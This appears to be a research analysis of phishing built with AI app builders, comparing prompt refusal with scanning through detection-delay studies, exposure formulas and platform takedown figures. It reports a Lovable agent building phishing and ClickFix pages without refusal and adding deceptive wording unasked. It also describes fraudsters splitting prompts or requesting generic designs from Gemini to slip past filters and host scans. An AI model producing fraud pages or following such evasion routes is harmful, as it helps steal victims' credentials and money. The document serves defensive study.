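Even a reviewer that sees all the parts together may not recognise the harm. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested this with security flaws that coding agents had introduced through a series of routine tasks. AI reviewers given the combined changes approved 24.8% of those that a working exploit had confirmed as vulnerable. When instructed to review the code as an attacker would, a small open model caught 88.4% of the vulnerable changes, with false alarms on 4.6% of real code changes. These figures don't carry over to phishing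 pages, but a builder should at least tell its reviewer to look for fraud and not just ask whether the project seems fine.

The argument starts to fail when the parts of the operation stay separate. For example, the email that brings victims to a phishing page may never pass through the builder. In Isak and Dressman's phishing checklist, five of the eight points concern the page and three concern the email. Missing the email is tolerable because it is of little use without a page behind its link.

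Fragments on different sites are a bigger problem. Lovable hosted the maths puzzle that led to a fake Microsoft login page elsewhere, so Lovable could inspect only part of the operation. If the fragments sit under several accounts on the same builder, the provider hosts the whole operation but still needs a reason to connect them.

An attacker can also export code and assemble it where the builder can't see it. The builder could repeat its project check when a user downloads or syncs code. That would catch a phishing page built in a single project, but not one that the attacker exported in parts from separate projects and accounts and assembled only on their own computer.

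## Detection delay compared with the life of a phishing campaign

Even a perfect scanner protects only the people who haven't opened the phishing page yet. Four intervals determine how many people that is. Oest and colleagues estimated all four in *Sunrise to Sunset*, using their 2018–2019 data from a large financial company:

| Interval | Average |
|---|---|
| Publication to first victim | 58 minutes |
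| First victim to detection | 8 hours 44 minutes |
| Detection to peak protection by browser warnings | About 7 hours |
| First victim to last victim | 21 hours 10 minutes |

The 58 minutes start at the first recorded visit by someone other than a victim. That visitor was probably the attacker testing the page, so the site may have gone online earlier. This first hour is especially useful to an AI app builder, which has the address before the attacker sends it to anyone.

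### When the victims arrive

The researchers could time visits because many phishing pages load images or scripts from the real company's servers, or send victims to the real site after they enter their details. Each of these requests left a record at the company, and the records covered 404,628 phishing addresses.

The paper's figure of 4.8 million victims is a count of recorded events from known customers. The average victim loaded 2.43 pages, so the number of people was lower. The researchers could not publish that number because of their agreement with the company.

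Oest and colleagues examined visits to phishing pages by customers whose accounts later suffered a break-in or a fraudulent transaction. About 63% of these customers visited the page before its address first appeared in a phishing feed, which the study counts as detection. (The paper gives 62.73% before detection and 37.73% after, which add up to slightly more than 100%.) If victims had arrived at a steady rate, only 41% would have visited before detection.

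Detection didn't protect everyone immediately, because browsers need time to receive an updated blocklist. An hour after detection, attacks on people whose browsers had built-in warnings were still 72% as effective as before. After two hours the figure was 44%, and from the seventh hour it stayed below 10%. A host that removes the page avoids this delay.

Complaints were also slow, with the first report from a recipient arriving an average of 9.6 hours after a campaign's first email. Lovable's 24-hour target for confirmed abuse reports starts only once a report arrives, so a case that took the full 24 hours would outlast the average campaign.

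Individual attacks differed widely from these averages. The largest 10% of attacks drew 89% of the victims. Grouped by domain, campaigns lasted 13.55 days on average, and the largest ran for 259 days. Another of the 20 largest, hosted on a free subdomain, drew all its 49,627 recorded customer visits in one day. Such subdomains made up only 0.79% of the phishing addresses, but three of the 20 largest campaigns used them.

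The study covers a single brand, and its method misses pages that keep every file on their own server and never link to the real company. The method captured about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated the brand. It might capture a smaller share of pages made with AI app builders, since models often redraw a logo in code instead of loading the original.

### Why other studies report minutes, days or weeks

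In *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues measured only the delay between a report and a browser warning. From May 2019 to January 2020, they put 2,862 harmless copies of PayPal's login page online, reported most of them immediately to several security organisations, and checked at least every ten minutes whether browsers blocked them. The fastest blocklists took about 55 minutes on average to block a plain page.

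Simple evasion delayed blocking considerably. When the researchers reported a shortened link that redirected to the page, Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox, took 2 hours 58 minutes to block the page itself. Microsoft's SmartScreen took 12 hours 45 minutes.

These times leave out pages that never reached a blocklist. Google blocked none of the test pages that hid the login form behind a CAPTCHA, and Microsoft blocked at most 43%. For pages that only visitors in the United States could open, Google blocked 20% when the researchers sent just the address and 91% when they used a tool that added a screenshot and other evidence. Even with this evidence, the typical page took over ten hours to reach the blocklist.

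*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long phishing sites stayed online after detection. The researchers took 286,237 addresses from a feed run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, and checked them every 30 minutes over five months. The mean lifetime was 54 hours, but the median was 5.5 hours.

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of sites survive for weeks. If nine sites last five hours each and the tenth lasts 20 days, the median is five hours and the mean is 52.5 hours. The median better describes a typical site, but the long-lived sites account for most of the total time online. Lifetimes also varied by brand, with a median of 1.8 hours for imitations of the US Postal Service and 8.7 hours for imitations of Facebook.

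None of these lifetimes includes the time before an address appeared in the feed. Lee and colleagues treat that gap as minimal and cite *Sunrise to Sunset*, but that paper found a gap of nearly nine hours, during which most of the victims arrived. It is also unclear who ended many of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the cases Lee and colleagues examined, the domain name had stopped working. A registrar could have suspended it, or the attacker abandoned it.

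Google Safe Browsing listed only 18% of the addresses, with a median delay of 5.8 hours and a mean of 108.7 hours. The paper also reports that 84% of sites were gone before Google detected them. That figure seems to come from comparing each site's lifetime with the mean delay, which makes Google look slower than it was in a typical case.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with about two hours for sites that changed once. They conclude that redesigning a page helps it survive, but long-lived sites may simply have had more time to change. The researchers checked every half hour, so they could record 100 changes only if a site lasted at least 50 hours.

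In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) measured how long phishing domains lasted, rather than individual pages. They collected 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. The median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for domains that criminals seemed to have registered, and 86 days for legitimate domains that criminals had hacked. After detection, domains stayed registered for another 11.5 days on average.

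The phishing didn't necessarily go on for weeks. A criminal may register a domain long before using it, and a hacked domain may have carried a legitimate site for years. After detection, a host can remove the page while the domain remains registered. Lim and colleagues excluded the domains of website builders, so their figures don't cover sites on shared domains such as lovable.app.

Mixing up these measurements can make defences look much faster than they are. In the average campaign from *Sunrise to Sunset*, a blocklist that started warning people 55 minutes after detection would be doing so more than nine and a half hours after the first victim's visit.

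Most of this data is several years old, but recent evidence suggests that blocklists still miss many harmful sites. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran a scam detector on a live stream of web addresses from 1 to 28 October 2026. It found 4,042 new scam sites, and at least 71% were missing from all four blocklists the researchers checked. The sites covered 17 types of scam, so the figure isn't specific to phishing.

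### Delays on free website builders

The closest evidence for AI app builders comes from free drag-and-drop website builders, an older kind of product. Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh studied 17 of these services in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022), which they later updated with data up to May 2023. Over six months, they found 31,405 phishing addresses from these services in posts on Twitter and Facebook. They reported each one to its host with a screenshot and the name of the imitated brand, then checked every ten minutes whether the site was still online.

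The free builders removed 29% of the phishing sites in the sample, with a median delay of 9 hours 43 minutes. In an equally large sample of phishing sites with their own domains, hosts removed 78%, with a median delay of 3 hours 47 minutes. Both medians cover only removed sites, and most of the sites on free builders were still online when the measurement ended.

Results varied widely from one builder to another:

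| Builder | Phishing addresses | Removed | Median time to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wix | 2,338 | 65% | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 59% | 45 minutes |
| Weebly | 7,031 | 59% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| Blogspot | 3,156 | 9% | 6 hours 51 minutes |
| Google Sites | 2,247 | 8% | 12 hours 22 minutes |
| WordPress | 786 | 5% | 20 hours 50 minutes |

The figures for all 17 builders imply an overall removal rate of about 34%, not 29%, so the totals are only approximate. That discrepancy is far too small to explain the differences between builders. Wix, 000webhost and Weebly usually answered the researchers' reports and followed up, while Google Sites acknowledged 15% of them and WordPress never replied. All these companies hosted websites for free, so free hosting doesn't necessarily lead to slow removal.

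Saha Roy and colleagues also explain why outsiders are slow to find these pages. The obstacles they describe don't slow the builder's own scan. Many security companies look for new phishing sites in the public logs of security certificates, but a site on one of these builders uses the builder's existing certificate and creates no new entry. Search engines are little help either, since Google had indexed only 4.1% of an earlier set of 25,200 phishing addresses on these builders. Detectors that treat new domains as suspicious can also miss these pages, because a page on a builder's subdomain appears to be as old as the builder. The median domain age was 13.7 years, compared with 71 days for ordinary phishing sites.

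### How many victims a scan comes too late for

The exposure share, *e*, is the fraction of a campaign's victims who arrive before the site is removed. To estimate it, suppose that victims arrive at a steady rate for 21 hours, that the site goes live at the time of the first visit, and that the scanner recognises and removes the page on its first run.

With one scan every 24 hours at a random time, there is a one-in-eight chance that the scan comes after the last victim. Otherwise, it comes halfway through the campaign on average. The exposure share is therefore:

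**e = 7/8 × 50% + 1/8 × 100% = 56%**

An hourly scan comes half an hour after the first visit on average. If victims arrive at a steady rate over a 21-hour campaign, only 2.4% of them arrive before that scan. If detection takes nine hours, 43% arrive before detection.

Victims in *Sunrise to Sunset* arrived faster early on, so two rates approximate their arrival better than one steady rate. The faster rate covers the 63% of victims who arrived in the first 8 hours 44 minutes, and the slower rate covers the rest, who arrived by 21 hours 10 minutes. The last column of the table also assumes that the site went live 58 minutes before the first victim arrived.

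| When the builder removes the site | Steady rate | Two measured rates | Two rates, with 58 minutes' head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily scan at a random time | 56% | 65% | 61% |
| Hourly scan at a random time | 2.4% | 3.6% | Almost 0% |
| Nine hours after the first visit | 43% | 64% | 64% |

The head start makes an hourly scan almost as good as a publish-time check that keeps the site offline until it passes, but it barely improves a daily scan. But an attacker who knew about the hourly scan could send the emails immediately after publishing, which would raise the exposure share back towards 3.6%.

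The two measured rates also reflect existing defences, because spam filters and browser warnings kept some people away from pages after detection. If nobody else detected a page, victims might keep arriving for days, and a daily scan would prevent a larger share of the harm than the table suggests.

Campaign length matters just as much. Campaigns lasted an average of 13.55 days when Oest and colleagues grouped addresses by domain. If victims arrived at a steady rate over that time, a daily scan would have an exposure share of only 3.7%. But these long campaigns often involved many pages. The largest had 41 reported addresses, and attackers moved to another page when one was blocklisted. On an app builder, each new project would restart the wait for a scan.

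The builder can avoid this by using the first page it catches to find the others. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. The system found 77,391 addresses that weren't in the researchers' original data. Of these, 80.5% later received a flag from at least one of 90 security tools, although a single flag is weak evidence that a site is harmful.

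### Combining refusal with scanning

Prompt-time refusal has no exposure share, because a page that the builder refuses to make never has a victim. A page that gets past refusal can still harm people in two ways: the scanner may miss it entirely, or catch it after some victims have visited. The share of harm that remains is:

**remaining harm = m · [1 − s · (1 − e)]**

Here *m* is the share of harmful sites that refusal misses, *s* is the share of those sites that the scanner catches, and *e* is the share of the caught sites' victims who arrive before removal. Suppose *m* is 40%, *s* is 80%, and *e* is 56%. Scanning then prevents 0.8 × (1 − 0.56), or 35%, of the harm from sites that refusal misses. The other 65% remains, which is 0.4 × 0.65, or 26%, of the harm that would occur without refusal or scanning.

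The next table uses the two measured arrival rates without the head start, so *e* is 65% for a daily scan and 3.6% for an hourly one. The values of *m* and *s* are invented.

| Refusal and scanner | Harm left with a daily scan | Harm left with an hourly scan | Harm left if the scan precedes publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal; scanner catches 80% | 72% | 23% | 20% |
| Refusal misses 40%; scanner catches 80% | 29% | 9% | 8% |
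| Refusal misses 40%; scanner catches 95% | 27% | 3% | 2% |
| Refusal misses 20%; scanner catches 80% | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Under these assumptions, refusal that misses 40% of harmful sites leaves 40% of the harm if there is no scanning. Without refusal, a daily scan leaves 72% of the harm and an hourly scan leaves 23%, so whether refusal or scanning is more effective depends on how often the scan runs.

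Speed also determines what a provider should improve first. With a daily scan, raising the scanner's recall from 80% to 95% prevents only another two percentage points of harm, because most victims visit the pages before the scanner catches them. With an hourly scan, the same improvement cuts the remaining harm by almost two-thirds. Scanning before publication instead of hourly prevents only about one more percentage point of harm.

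The formula treats every campaign as equally harmful, although a few large ones produce most of the victims. It also assumes that criminals don't try again after a refusal or takedown.

Faster removal may not discourage phishers much. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied about 28,000 domains that criminals had registered for phishing. How quickly registrars dealt with abuse had little effect on how many of these domains they attracted. The researchers suggest that even a page that is online only briefly can collect enough passwords to be profitable. Free services such as web hosting were associated with an 88% rise in phishing domains. The study left out subdomains like those on app builders, but it suggests that a faster scan would reduce the number of victims per site more than the number of attempts.

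### When both controls miss the same sites

In the formula, *s* has to be the scanner's recall for sites that got past refusal. That may be lower than its recall for phishing sites in general, because some of the tricks that get a page past refusal also help it evade the scanner.

Suppose criminals attempt 100 phishing sites, of which 60 are plain copies of a login page and 40 are evasive. Refusal stops 54 of the plain ones and six of the evasive ones, so it misses 40 sites. The scanner can detect every plain page and half of the evasive ones, which would give it a recall of 80% if it scanned all 100 sites. But it scans only the 40 that refusal missed, which are six plain pages and 34 evasive ones. It detects 23 of them, so its recall is 57.5%.

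With an hourly scan, the remaining harm is then 18%, twice the 9% in the table. With a daily scan, it rises only from 29% to 32%, because much of the harm happens before the scan runs.

Pages that only lead visitors elsewhere are likely to get past both a prompt filter and a scanner, because they contain little for either to flag. About 24% of the Google Sites addresses that Saha Roy and colleagues collected led to a page with a button that opened a phishing site on another domain. The CAPTCHA pages in *PhishTime* also contain little to flag.

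Other tricks, such as splitting a task across several prompts, work mainly against the filter. If the whole login form ends up on one published page, the scanner should detect it about as well as any other phishing page. Adding a scan would therefore help an app builder more if its criminal users mostly split their requests than if they mostly publish redirects.

A builder could measure the overlap by testing itself the way *PhishTime* tested blocklists. Its staff could make harmless imitations of phishing pages, including evasive ones, publish those that got past the filters, and record how many the scanner caught and how long each detection took.

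## What platforms and investigators report from real operations

No AI app builder appears to have published a test of that kind. The public evidence consists of counts, with organisations variously counting harmful links in email, blocked projects, removed sites and closed accounts. Lovable is the best-documented builder because an outside investigator and the company both published figures in 2025.

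### The Lovable case

From February 2025, Proofpoint detected tens of thousands of harmful Lovable URLs a month in its email data. One campaign that February, which hid a fake Microsoft login page behind a maths puzzle, sent hundreds of thousands of messages and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Two campaigns in June were much smaller. One sent nearly 3,500 messages linking to a fake UPS site, and the other sent nearly 10,000 linking to a page that imitated Aave, a cryptocurrency service.

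In most of these campaigns, the Lovable page sent visitors to another site. The Aave page sent them to one probably designed to empty their cryptocurrency wallets. A German campaign in late July used a Lovable page as a fake invoice download and hosted the malware on Dropbox. The UPS page, however, collected card details inside the Lovable app, which led Proofpoint to check what safeguards Lovable had.

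Researchers met no refusals when they used one or two prompts to build working phishing sites, including the server code, and a working page for ClickFix, a trick that persuades visitors to run a harmful command on their own computers. Lovable's agent also added deceptive wording that the researchers hadn't asked for. When they described a similar project to ChatGPT, it replied that building one would break OpenAI's rules.

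Lovable introduced its prompt-time and post-deployment controls in July. It matched some of Proofpoint's findings to a group of phishing sites its staff had already discovered, but other findings were new to the company. On 18 August, Andriushchenko reported that Lovable was blocking about 1,000 projects a day and that staff had removed more than 300 sites in two weeks. Lovable planned to add checks on user accounts that autumn.

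Proofpoint sells email security, and it advises organisations to consider allowing only approved web addresses on frequently abused services, a rule that email-security products can enforce. Its count is still valuable because it doesn't depend on Lovable's records. But Proofpoint counted web addresses, and one site can have many, so the count can't be converted into a number of phishing sites or victims.

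Proofpoint does not appear to have published a comparable monthly figure for any month after July, and Lovable does not appear to have released a newer dated count of blocks or removals.

The best 2026 figure for Lovable's size comes from KIberblick, which used a web archive to report 159,041 projects for December 2025 to September 2026. If Lovable had kept blocking 1,000 projects a day, it would have blocked about 300,000 in those months, nearly twice as many. The archive is incomplete, so this comparison can't give a rate of abuse, but it is a reason not to assume that every blocked project would otherwise have gone online.

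### Why 14,000 blocks don't beat 300 removals

Lovable's August figures work out at about 47 blocked projects for every site that staff removed. This ratio may overstate how well refusal works, because one fraudster may start ten projects before giving up, and each would count as a separate block. Andriushchenko also doesn't say in the post at what stage the blocks happened, so some may have come after the agent had finished the page.

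The 300 removals are just as hard to interpret, because the post doesn't say whether they include sites that the daily scan removed automatically.

Lovable's totals of 14,000 blocked projects and 300 removed sites don't show how well refusal or removal worked, because very different success rates could produce the same totals. If every blocked project would have become a separate phishing site and another 400 got through, refusal would have stopped 97% of the harmful sites and staff would have removed three-quarters of the rest. If nine in ten blocks were retries or mistakes and 5,000 harmful sites got through, refusal would have stopped 22% and staff would have removed 6% of the rest.

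### Data that would settle it

A useful first measure would be Proofpoint's monthly count of harmful Lovable addresses from February 2025 to the present, made by the same method throughout and divided by the number of published Lovable projects. Dividing by projects would account for any growth in Lovable. If harmful addresses halved while published projects doubled, for example, the number per project would have fallen by three-quarters.

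The count would also need a comparison with builders that didn't change their controls that July, because overall phishing levels rise and fall too. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) shows that the number of phishing email campaigns reported to the group fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. A drop in harmful Lovable links that winter could have come entirely from the general decline.

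Even a clear improvement would show only the combined effect of the two controls, because Lovable introduced them in the same month. To measure them separately, Lovable could have the prompt filter log prompts without refusing them for a random share of accounts, while leaving the scanner on for everyone. The test should be short, because some fraudsters would get pages that the filter would have refused. A safer option is to keep both controls on and check whether the filter had passed the prompts behind each harmful site found later, and how many people visited the site before its removal.

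Staff would also have to look for sites that both controls missed. They could inspect a random sample of published projects, but if one in 1,000 is harmful, they would have to check 10,000 to find about ten.

### What other hosts publish

Replit and Netlify publish little that can be compared with Lovable's figures. Replit invites security organisations to arrange automated reporting, but its reporting page gives no response time. The public record on Netlify is mostly individual complaints, such as *Phishing site impersonating email provider*, a forum post about a page that threatened to deactivate people's email accounts.

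Vercel, the company behind v0, says in a moderation report that it acted on 8,460 phishing cases, more than half of everything it moderated. It found 46% of them itself and learned of the rest from outsiders. Outsiders also reported 266 of the 284 cryptocurrency phishing cases, which Vercel counted separately. The figures cover all of Vercel's hosting, so v0's share is unknown. Vercel doesn't state the period they cover, though the report refers to 2024.

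Vercel doesn't report its median time to act. It says the figure should be grouped by country and that it doesn't record where reports come from, but an overall median wouldn't require locations.

One public complaint suggests that some abuse reports take a long time to resolve. The security company Group-IB, acting for Morocco's football federation, asked on Vercel's community forum for the suspension of a fake ticket site at v0-caf-tickets.vercel.app, which it had already reported through Vercel's abuse form. The address suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone built the site with v0. People rarely post about reports that a host handled promptly, so this complaint may not be typical.

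Cloudflare received 258,592 reports of phishing in content it hosted in the second half of 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* for that period. It acted on 177,864 of them, or 69%, and acted another 237,822 times on its own initiative. The share of reports it acted on rose from 31% in the first half of the year, which may be partly because Cloudflare handled many trademark complaints as phishing in the second half.

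| Host and period | Phishing cases acted on | Found by the host itself | Time to act | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable, August 2025 | About 1,000 projects a day blocked for any violation, plus 300 sites removed in two weeks | Not published | Target of 24 hours after a confirmed report | Not published |
| Vercel, about 2024 | 8,460 | 46% | Not published | Not published |
| Cloudflare, second half of 2025 | 415,686 | 57% | Median under an hour for the 89% of reports handled by software | 840, outcomes not published |

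Cloudflare's counts can change after publication. It first reported 385,385 actions on its own initiative for the second half of 2024, but a later edition gave 194,002 for the same period. The count for the next half-year was 82,498, which is a drop of 79% from the original figure but 57% from the revised one.

### How reliable are outside reports?

Hosts can't simply remove whatever people report. In *Namecheap phishing report data for 2025*, Levy (2026) forwarded figures from the domain registrar Namecheap to a mailing list of ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. Namecheap received 432,796 phishing reports in 2025 and confirmed 27% of them. Some of the other 73% may also have been accurate, since a page could have disappeared or shown Namecheap's staff a harmless version. Levy works for another registrar, and registrars have an interest in showing how much of their abuse workload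 goes to reports they can't confirm.

Some complaints are dishonest. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people are using AI to exploit the legal process for copyright takedowns. Its staff review every notice of illegal content submitted under EU rules before acting on it. This protects honest site owners from malicious complaints, but a phishing campaign can easily end before staff review the notice.

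### The first harmonised EU reports

The EU's Digital Services Act should eventually make such comparisons easier. Since February 2024, online services have had to report at least once a year on their moderation, including how much content they took down and how often their automated tools made mistakes, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Companies used to choose their own formats and categories, but the first reports on a common template came out in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) lists scams and fraud among the areas that readers can now compare.

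The first round of reports adds very little about AI app builders. The Commission's list covers only very large platforms and search engines, and no AI app builder is on it. Google's entry covers Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube, but not Google Sites or Firebase, where its customers host websites. According to the text of the reporting rules on Lexaris, a legal database, the law also exempts micro and small companies, which may include some young builders.

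A short report from Publitas (2026), a small platform that hosts online catalogues, shows what useful reporting could look like and includes categories of data that Lovable's announcement lacks. In 2025, Publitas took 47 actions against phishing. It detected 45 of the cases itself, closed 44 accounts and received no requests to reinstate them.

The law also leads companies to disclose more about scanning than about refusal, because they must report how they moderate content, and a refused request may never produce any content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives data only for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. Its overview describes how Anthropic trains its models to avoid harmful output, but notes that this protection also applies to parts of the service outside the law. A builder could therefore comply and still publish nothing about how many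 honest requests it refused.

### Closed accounts and reversed decisions

Hosts also act against the accounts behind phishing sites. Vercel restricted the account in 43% of its phishing cases, suspended a service in 53%, and limited the visibility of content in the rest.

Appeals offer a rough check on mistaken bans. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The figures don't separate phishing from other reasons for bans, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. If the reversals were correct, 10.6% of the appealed bans were mistakes, and so were at least 0.37% of all bans. If the other bans were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because honest users have more reason to appeal than criminals, but the range from 42,000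 to 1.2 million is too wide to give a precise error rate.

Cloudflare received 840 appeals, or one for every 495 phishing actions. The low rate is encouraging, but it isn't an error rate, because some honest customers may have fixed a hacked site without appealing and others may never have learned how to appeal.

### After the takedown

Akamai, which sells website security and content delivery, found that criminals often prepare for their sites to be taken down. Pogorelec describes a retail scam from Akamai's 2026 report that used more than 1,200 look-alike shop domains, all on one IP address and with similar code. In a ticket scam, several fake sites sent victims' details to the same collection system. Removing one site therefore left the others working, and replacements could appear within hours.

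Sharing parts this way makes rebuilding easy, but it also gives defenders a better target. A host that removed the server behind that one IP address could have taken all 1,200 shops offline, at least until the criminals moved them.

In *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived*, Lagonsin (2026) reported another Akamai finding: the average phishing campaign lasted 48.3 days in late 2025 but only 22 days in the second quarter of 2026. Faster takedowns could explain the change, but criminals could also be abandoning sites sooner because new ones cost almost nothing. In that case, shorter campaigns wouldn't mean fewer victims.

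Outsider, a phishing kit that criminals could rent, remained in use after a large takedown. Mascellino reports in *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (2026) that Google sued the group behind the kit on 12 June 2026, and that the FBI announced a joint operation with Google and the network company Lumen the next day. The FBI seized the main servers, an online shop, about $100,000 and thousands of domains. Within a month, Group-IB had found more than 700 new phishing pages made with the kit.

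Whether that counts as survival depends on what Group-IB counted. The article's headline gives 700 new pages, but its text also calls them domains. Before the operation, Group-IB had found more than 100,000 pages in six months and linked more than 10,000 domains to the kit. If the 700 are pages, monthly activity fell by about 96%. If they are domains, and the earlier 10,000 also date from those six months, it fell by about 58%. Either drop would be substantial, which suggests that the takedown did a lot of good, at least for a month. Group-IB sells brand protection and recommends continuous monitoring for brand abuse, so it has a commercial reason to stress that the threat remains.

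### When the AI tool never hosts the page

The Outsider case also shows how criminals can get around both controls at an AI company. In *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*, James (2026) reports that the FBI tied the kit to 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses. According to CyberScoop, the kit cost as little as $88 a week, and its sellers gave buyers step-by-step instructions for generating custom phishing pages with Google's Gemini and other AI platforms.

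*Google sues Chinese smishing ring using Gemini AI for phishing pages*, an article by the email company Paubox, summarises the method Google described in its complaint. The buyers asked for generic web design without mentioning fraud, so their requests contained little that a filter could detect. They then pasted the code into Outsider's own system, so any scan Google might run on sites it hosts would miss the finished page.

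Google was an interested party because it brought the lawsuit, the kit impersonated it, and the criminals had used its model, Gemini. The complaint doesn't establish how many of the kit's pages came from AI. Outsider also included 267 ready-made templates, which would have worked even if Gemini had refused every malicious request. The seizures were more effective because they hit the servers and payments that all the buyers depended on.

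Live control was another reason to use Outsider's servers. The kit let a criminal watch what a victim typed and ask for a texted security code at the right moment, whereas many of the pages discussed so far only save a password. An app builder's database could also support live control, but a group that already sells such a system has little reason to move it to a host that can read its source code.

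### Do criminals just move to another tool?

Phishing on free hosts has repeatedly shifted from one company to another. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026), of the research firm Interisle, attribute a drop in the total in their 2025 study largely to less phishing on Google's Blogspot. The total rose again in the 2026 study, apparently because criminals used other providers' subdomains much more. The five most abused providers have also changed often over six years of studies. Strutt and Piscitello name v0 among the tools that make such hosts attractive, because it can produce close copies of brand pages with working logins.

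This pattern fits displacement but doesn't prove it. To show that tighter controls at one host pushed criminals to another, researchers would have to follow the same groups across both, for example through reused code or the same Telegram account. Without that evidence, it's also possible that new criminals started on the second host while the old ones gave up.

Attackers can also use smaller or less familiar platforms. *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform* (Davison, 2026) reports that Kaspersky found more than 8,000 phishing emails in 30 days that used Tencent EdgeOne Pages, a service for building and hosting web apps with AI. Kaspersky had earlier described similar attacks through Bubble, another AI app builder. The EdgeOne pages had fields for a name, email address and password and almost nothing else, so a scanner that depends on brand logos would probably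 have missed them. Kaspersky recommends anti-phishing filters at the email gateway, a product it sells. Its figure counts emails, so a handful of pages could account for all of them.

Criminals can also avoid mainstream tools. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes BlueKit, a phishing kit with AI built in. Malwarebytes has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against such attacks, but Outsider's weekly subscription independently shows that there is a market for ready-made phishing.

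Free hosting is only part of the problem. In *Nearly 40,000 phishing attacks hit US financial firms in H1 2026*, Udinmwen (2026) reports Netcraft's finding that one in eight of those phishing addresses used free hosting. An unknown share of these roughly 5,000 addresses came from AI app builders. Even perfect controls on every free host would leave at least seven-eighths of the addresses in place. Netcraft sells detection and takedown services to the financial industry, and it announced in September that five more of the twelve largest US financial institutions had become customers that year (Netcraft, 2026).

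The share may be higher outside US finance. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* analyses 29,300 phishing indicators and links nearly a third to hosting platforms, which may include paid ones. The article calls for hosts to report abuse in a standard way. This would also help researchers see where criminals go when one host handles abuse better.

### What higher costs can achieve

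Controls still benefit the public when abusers move to other tools, though less than they otherwise would. Moving takes time, and some people who would misuse a free, easy tool won't look for a criminal kit. Group-IB counted just over 230 buyers of Outsider, whereas anyone with an email address can try some app builders.

The size of the cost depends on how refusal and scanning combine. If a filter refuses a share *p* of a fraudster's attempts, and each attempt is independent, then on average:

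**refusals before the first success = p / (1 − p)**

A filter that refuses 60% of attempts causes an average of 1.5 refusals per successful page, and one that refuses 90% causes nine. If rewording a request takes five minutes, nine refusals delay the fraudster by 45 minutes. That is a nuisance, but it would hardly deter someone whose page then stays online for a full day.

Suppose an hourly scan catches every page and the fraudster publishes a replacement immediately after each scan. To keep a page online for 21 hours, the fraudster needs 21 pages, and will face an average of 189 refusals and spend almost 16 hours rewording prompts to get them. The fraudster also has to send a new round of messages for each replacement.

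Real fraudsters would do better than this because they would learn which wording gets through, copy the first successful page and prepare the others in advance. A builder can remove much of that advantage by matching new projects against removed ones and closing connected accounts. Otherwise, the 21 pages may take little more work than the first. But these measures also make the Outsider kit look cheap at $88 a week, which gives fraudsters a reason to move to a service that no app builder controls.
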